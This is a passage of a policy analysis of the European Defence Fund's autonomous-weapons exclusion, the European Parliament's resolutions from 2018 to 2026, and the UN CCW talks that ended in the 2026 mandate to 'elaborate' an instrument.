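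In *The European Defence Fund*, a report for the Barcelona peace research institute Centre Delàs, Brunet (2024) called the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise". Brunet argued that the independent experts can hardly reach a different view of a project if they have only the applicant's description of it. Several members of the Parliament and the European Ombudsman had also complained about secrecy and the reliance on self-assessment.

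In May 2024 the European Network Against Arms Trade, a campaign group that worked with Brunet, asked the Commission for its documents on the legal and ethical checks of 101 projects. The Commission identified four. The guide for applicants was already public, but the Commission refused to release two guidance notes on the law of war and a description of its method, saying that disclosure would seriously harm its decision-making. The group appealed, and on 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered the defence department to release all three. Brunet found little in them beyond lists of treaties and references.

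This shows that outsiders cannot tell how well the checks work, but not that the Fund has paid for a forbidden weapon. Brunet studied six projects, which together received €396.7 million, out of the 60 chosen in the first round. They include a patrol ship, armoured vehicles, medical countermeasures and a high-altitude surveillance system. The project closest to what the clause forbids is on air combat by crewed aircraft and drones together. Brunet found it suspicious that the Commission had excluded no company from that round under the EU's general financial rules. But those rules are separate from the clause on autonomous weapons, and the Commission may have excluded no company because none gave it grounds to. To settle the matter, the Commission would have to publish its reasoning on at least one difficult case.

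### Whether the clause will last

The first major revision of the Fund, Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of December 2025, did not change Article 10, which contains the clause. It opened the Fund to Ukraine, rewrote the article on disruptive technologies and added rules on combining money from different programmes. Ukrainian companies can therefore join projects under the same exclusion, although Ukraine has more experience than any EU member of using drones that find their own targets.

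The exclusion faces a greater risk in 2028, when the European Competitiveness Fund proposed by the Commission would repeal the 2021 regulation. The exclusion would end with it unless the Parliament and the Council write an equivalent into the new law. In January 2026 the Parliament asked for the new fund to keep "all the criteria and modalities" of the existing defence programmes, and mentioned those of the European Defence Fund in particular. That request would cover the exclusion, but it is in a non-binding resolution and does not mention autonomous weapons.

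No other EU law would impose the same restriction. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The Parliament's later resolutions

On 20 January 2021 the Parliament voted by 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, for a resolution on artificial intelligence and international law. It recalled the 2018 position, as Turek notes, and called for a ban on weapons without any human control, but accepted lethal autonomous weapons as a last resort if they were under strict human control. No such weapon could exist under the 2018 definition. Critics reasonably found the text too weak. Like the Parliament's 2014 wording, a ban on weapons without *any* control would still allow one whose operator merely presses a button on cue.

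In February 2022 the members were clearer in their annual resolution on defence policy, insisting on the need to start negotiations on a treaty to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons". A week later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Parliament, drones have since caused more casualties there than any other weapon.

The European Parliament's annual resolution of 21 January 2026, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026), does not mention a ban, a treaty on autonomous weapons or human control. It uses "autonomous" mostly to describe Europe's ability to act without the United States. It applies the word to weapons only once, favourably, in a paragraph urging European armies to learn from Ukraine's "unmanned and autonomous systems". Members could have repeated their earlier demand where they regretted the weakening of arms control and called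 on the EU to do more about it, but they singled out weapons of mass destruction instead.

A day later, the Parliament adopted the resolution *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. One of its 327 paragraphs, paragraph 180, covers human control over weapons. In it, the Parliament asks member states to govern new weapons by international law and a "human-in-the-loop principle", so that people keep meaningful control over lethal force. Taken literally, that principle is stricter than the 2018 text, because it would require a person to order every attack. But the paragraph does not include a call for a ban or a treaty.

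Other paragraphs are hard to reconcile with it. Paragraph 177 recalls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, and the technology that allowed its drones to "autonomously identify and engage military targets". The members recalled this as a reason to promote AI in the European drone industry, and they encouraged the Defence Fund to keep supporting work on autonomous operation and navigation. They also wanted swarm autonomy in Europe's defence industry and training in autonomous targeting. Yet paragraph 179 warns that fully autonomous drones could lead to swarm attacks and targeted assassinations. (The recommendation of strike teams with "autonomous decision cycles" sounds more alarming than it is. It follows praise for Ukraine's decentralised units, so it probably means that soldiers should decide without waiting for headquarters.)

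Paragraph 134 may matter more for the funding rules. It says that funding for drones should depend "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance, which would rule out an ethics check. The heading above it refers to environmental, social and governance conditions, so the members may have meant to rule out only those. A resolution cannot override the 2021 regulation, but a negotiator who wanted to leave the exclusion out of the new fund's rules could quote the paragraph.

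The European Commission answered the resolution paragraph by paragraph in its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*. It wrote at length about supply chains, small companies and testing sites, but did not reply to paragraphs 177, 179 or 180. Paragraph 180 is addressed to the member states, which may explain why it got no reply, and the Commission skipped many other paragraphs too. Still, the Commission runs the Fund and applies a test of meaningful human control to it, so it could have said something about how the test works.

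Human control was still on members' agenda in July 2026, when a committee of the Parliament held a workshop on it, but workshops do not adopt positions.

The Parliament has not withdrawn its call for a ban and still supports meaningful human control, but it now gives less priority to a treaty. The best evidence comes from two annual defence resolutions, which are comparable because they are the same kind of text. The demand for a treaty in the 2022 resolution is missing from the 2026 one. The war in Ukraine is a likely reason, though neither resolution gives one.

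The sizes of the majorities are much weaker evidence. About 82% of those voting supported the resolution in 2018, 53% in 2021 and 77% in January 2026, but the resolutions differed in scope. The 2021 text also dealt with civilian uses of AI and its use by public authorities, and the 2026 text was mainly about building and buying drones. The membership had also changed through two elections and the United Kingdom's departure. The 2026 total does not separate members who voted for the resolution to get more interceptors built from those who voted for it because of paragraph 180.

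## The EU common position and the UN talks, 2018 to 2026

When the Parliament voted in September 2018, the EU's 28 governments disagreed about whether autonomous weapons needed new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots set out several of their positions later that month. Austria, with Brazil and Chile, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. France and Germany proposed a political declaration. Germany saw it as a step towards new law, while France thought it was enough. Ireland thought it "premature" to negotiate. Italy believed existing rules could deal with the concerns, and wanted the UN talks to consider the benefits of autonomy too. Belgium's government was ignoring its parliament's calls for a ban. Denmark rarely contributed to the talks, although it had 17 foreign ministry staff working on technology diplomacy.

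The Netherlands also opposed new law, arguing that good programming before deployment would provide enough "meaningful human control". Austria and its partners used the same phrase to argue for a treaty. So even if every government had endorsed the phrase, they would still have had to agree on what the EU should ask for in Geneva.

### The common position that never came

The Parliament wanted the EU to adopt a common position before the CCW's parties met in November 2018. A common position would have obliged every member state to bring its own policy into line, but the EU appears never to have adopted one, and the members kept separate policies. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four countries from outside Europe proposed treaty negotiations. The other 24 EU members did not sign the proposal.

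EU diplomats make joint statements at the UN, which are the nearest thing to a common policy. They delivered one in Geneva two weeks before the Parliament's vote, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (European Union, 2018). Seven years later they delivered *EU Statement* (European Union, 2025) to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and a month after that they sent the CCW a working paper (European Union, 2025).

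| Text | On human control | On the aim |
|---|---|---|
| EU statement, August 2018 | Humans must "remain in control" of development, deployment and use | More talks in the CCW |
| Parliament's resolution, September 2018 | "Meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets | A binding treaty that prohibits LAWS |
| EU statement, October 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | "Possible prohibition and regulation" |
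| EU working paper, November 2025 | The same phrase | Support for a two-tier approach, with "concrete results" by the end of 2026 |

None of the three EU texts describes human control as "meaningful". The August 2018 statement contains most of what Mogherini told the Parliament two weeks later. The EU therefore held these views before the vote, so their resemblance to parts of the resolution does not show that the Parliament changed anyone's mind.

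The phrase in the 2025 texts was already in use in the CCW. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper by the chair of the talks with "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its title. The phrase combines "judgment", the Pentagon's preferred word, with the campaigners' "control". Article 36 would have agreed that the control a weapon needs depends on its surroundings. But "context-appropriate", unlike "meaningful", does not imply a minimum, so a government could argue that very little control is appropriate at sea or against incoming missiles.

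In 2018 the EU asked only for the talks to continue. By 2025 it supported a mix of bans and rules, but it wrote of "possible" prohibition and did not say that the result should be legally binding, which was the core of the Parliament's request.

### What the UN talks settled before 2026

At their meeting in November 2018, ten weeks after the Parliament's vote, the CCW's parties gave the experts another seven days of talks in 2019. They did not take up a proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile to negotiate a treaty.

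A year later the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. These confirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They refer to "human-machine interaction" rather than meaningful human control, and allow it to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. That wording suited the Dutch argument of 2018, since programming is one of those stages.

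The next idea was to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended a version that would ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict, and weapons that target people. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area and duration of use. In 2022 France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other European countries proposed a version with a much narrower ban, covering only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few armies would want such a weapon, so governments can all support the two-tier approach while disagreeing about nearly every weapon an army might buy.

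The consensus rule slowed the talks, and supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second, resolution 79/62 of December 2024, led to informal consultations in New York the following May. The resolutions could not start CCW negotiations, but the votes showed that few governments were openly opposed.

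Meanwhile the experts' task became more specific. Their 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties asked them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of guidelines. The 2023 mandate was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, according to a Dutch briefing, Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

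The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a LAWS as a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Unlike the Parliament's definition, this one does not mention control. The Phalanx gun and the radar-hunting Harpy would both be LAWS, and separate rules would determine how an army may use them. This is clearer than the 2018 resolution, which put the hardest question, what counts as meaningful human control, inside the definition. It also allows the EU to call for human control "over LAWS", which would be a contradiction under the Parliament's definition.

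Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70.

### The report of September 2026

The experts met for the last time under that mandate in the week ending 4 September 2026. During the meeting, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that most countries there supported the draft but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that international humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war. Russia, India and Turkey supported that view. Two diplomats said that the United States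 had formally approached at least six countries to win their backing.

The *Washington Post* later reconstructed the final day from documents and three people familiar with the talks. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists what American and Russian diplomats removed:

- a requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
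- a reference to ethical considerations in their use
- human review, before a strike, of military targets identified by AI

This happened in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no campaigners present. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that the heaviest revision took place in the last 15 hours.

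The deletions matter because they concern the parts of human control that an inspector could check. The clause on reviewing targets would have applied even to systems like Lavender, which only propose whom to attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive contains similar safeguards. American diplomats were therefore opposing internationally some of what the Pentagon still required at home, although it was then rewriting the directive.

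The group adopted the shortened report by consensus. In den Bosch presented it a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and said they still required human judgement and control, and required people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. If he was right, the text kept part of what "predictable" was meant to secure. Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and last-minute changes by a few delegations, but still wanted to use the report as the basis for negotiations.

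Russia's delegate welcomed the report but rejected that next step. The delegate saw no convincing case for "any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions" and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The delegate also said that human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it took, and that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions". By 2026, even the main opponent of a treaty accepted human control as a principle, and the dispute was over whether each state could decide for itself what that principle required of its army.

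### The push for a protocol

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new CCW protocol within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold 2026) reports that an expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year. The seven left the choice of which weapons to ban to the negotiators, who would start from the September report. Belgium and Ireland, two of the three EU members among the seven, had opposed or avoided such negotiations in 2018.

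Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, issued a slower plan on 23 October, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that six days later 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations", with nine abstaining. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The State Department declined to comment on ongoing negotiations when asked about Schialer's plan.

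### The Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November with a dispute over who could speak. Russia refused to adopt the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had stopped two smaller CCW meetings the same way the week before. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and any state to be able to halt them for breaking this rule. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) explains that the EU was the main target because its diplomats had often used their time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, called the condition "a prospective veto". Germany, Britain and the United States also objected.

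The quarrel showed the limits of the common position the Parliament had asked for. The EU is only an observer in the CCW, while its member states are parties. Even a perfect common position would have needed 27 governments to defend it in the talks, and any other party could still have blocked the result.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the following days. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, and the account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but it is specific about the wording. Schialer's plan had a clear majority early in the week, while about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline instead. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the plan's operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted to "consider and formulate"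 rather than "negotiate", and to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Others wanted the new text mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

On Friday afternoon a compromise proposing a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, although few delegates seemed to know what that was. Overnight the supporters of a treaty conceded more. The protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both phrases were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

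Conference president Julien Thöni said that the 128 states would start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The states have not decided whether it will be binding.

Reports differ about who was to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations. According to a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, nearly 100 countries supported talks on a binding ban, and the United States was among those opposed to such a mandate. These accounts are compatible, since both governments resisted a binding commitment and Russia held out longest over the final wording.

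Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The new mandate goes further than those of 2021 and 2023 because the experts must now draft an instrument, not just measures or elements. Losing the promise of a protocol and the reference to prohibitions is more serious than the change of verb. Russia itself sponsored the 2019 General Assembly resolution that told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty in 2024. But the committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention and could settle disputes by a vote, whereas in the CCW one government can keep the instrument voluntary or block it.

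Of the "legally binding instrument" that the Parliament requested in 2018, the mandate of 2026 contains only the word "instrument".

### Did the resolution change anyone's position?

Little changed soon after the vote, which is the best period for judging the resolution's direct influence because other causes had not had time to accumulate. The EU did not adopt the common position, and the CCW's parties chose more discussion. Neither of the EU's 2025 texts mentions the Parliament's resolution, although the October statement mentions the General Assembly's. Campaigners immediately used the Parliament's resolution to press EU governments, but this shows only that they found it useful.

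Austria cannot have taken its policy from the Parliament. Its paper with Brazil and Chile, dated 30 August 2018, came before the resolution and called for a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions. The wording is so close to the resolution's that Austria may have influenced the Parliament, or campaigners may have influenced both.

Belgium and Ireland are harder to explain. Belgium's government had faced demands for a ban from its own parliament, which, unlike the European Parliament, can bring it down. Ireland had said in 2018 that negotiations were premature, an objection that weakens with every year of talks. Either government may also have taken the European Parliament's vote into account, but there were so many other pressures that their change of position is weak evidence of the vote's influence.

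The people involved in 2026 gave other reasons. Austria's delegate said in September that the country was heeding "the renewed call" of the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric. Guterres had called the weapons "morally repugnant" in 2018, and he and Spoljaric have jointly appealed for new rules since 2023. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported their most recent appeal, in August 2026, which warned about a "moral red line". An ICRC adviser told Løvold that states were preparing draft mandates in response to that appeal. The ICRC has an interest in saying so, but Austria's statement supports it. Six governments, the ICRC and campaigners also held a forum in New York in September, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government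 leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026).

These organisations also kept the principle in use without depending on the Parliament. During the Review Conference, the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026).

Reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in the war in Ukraine made the subject more urgent, and Løvold links them to the campaigners' demand for a deadline. But the war also gave European governments a reason to buy such weapons, and Russia's quarrel with the EU became a reason for it to obstruct the CCW. By January 2026 the Parliament had left the demand for a treaty out of its annual defence resolution. Ten months later three EU governments were in Geneva asking for a treaty, with less recent support from the Parliament than they would have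 had in 2018.
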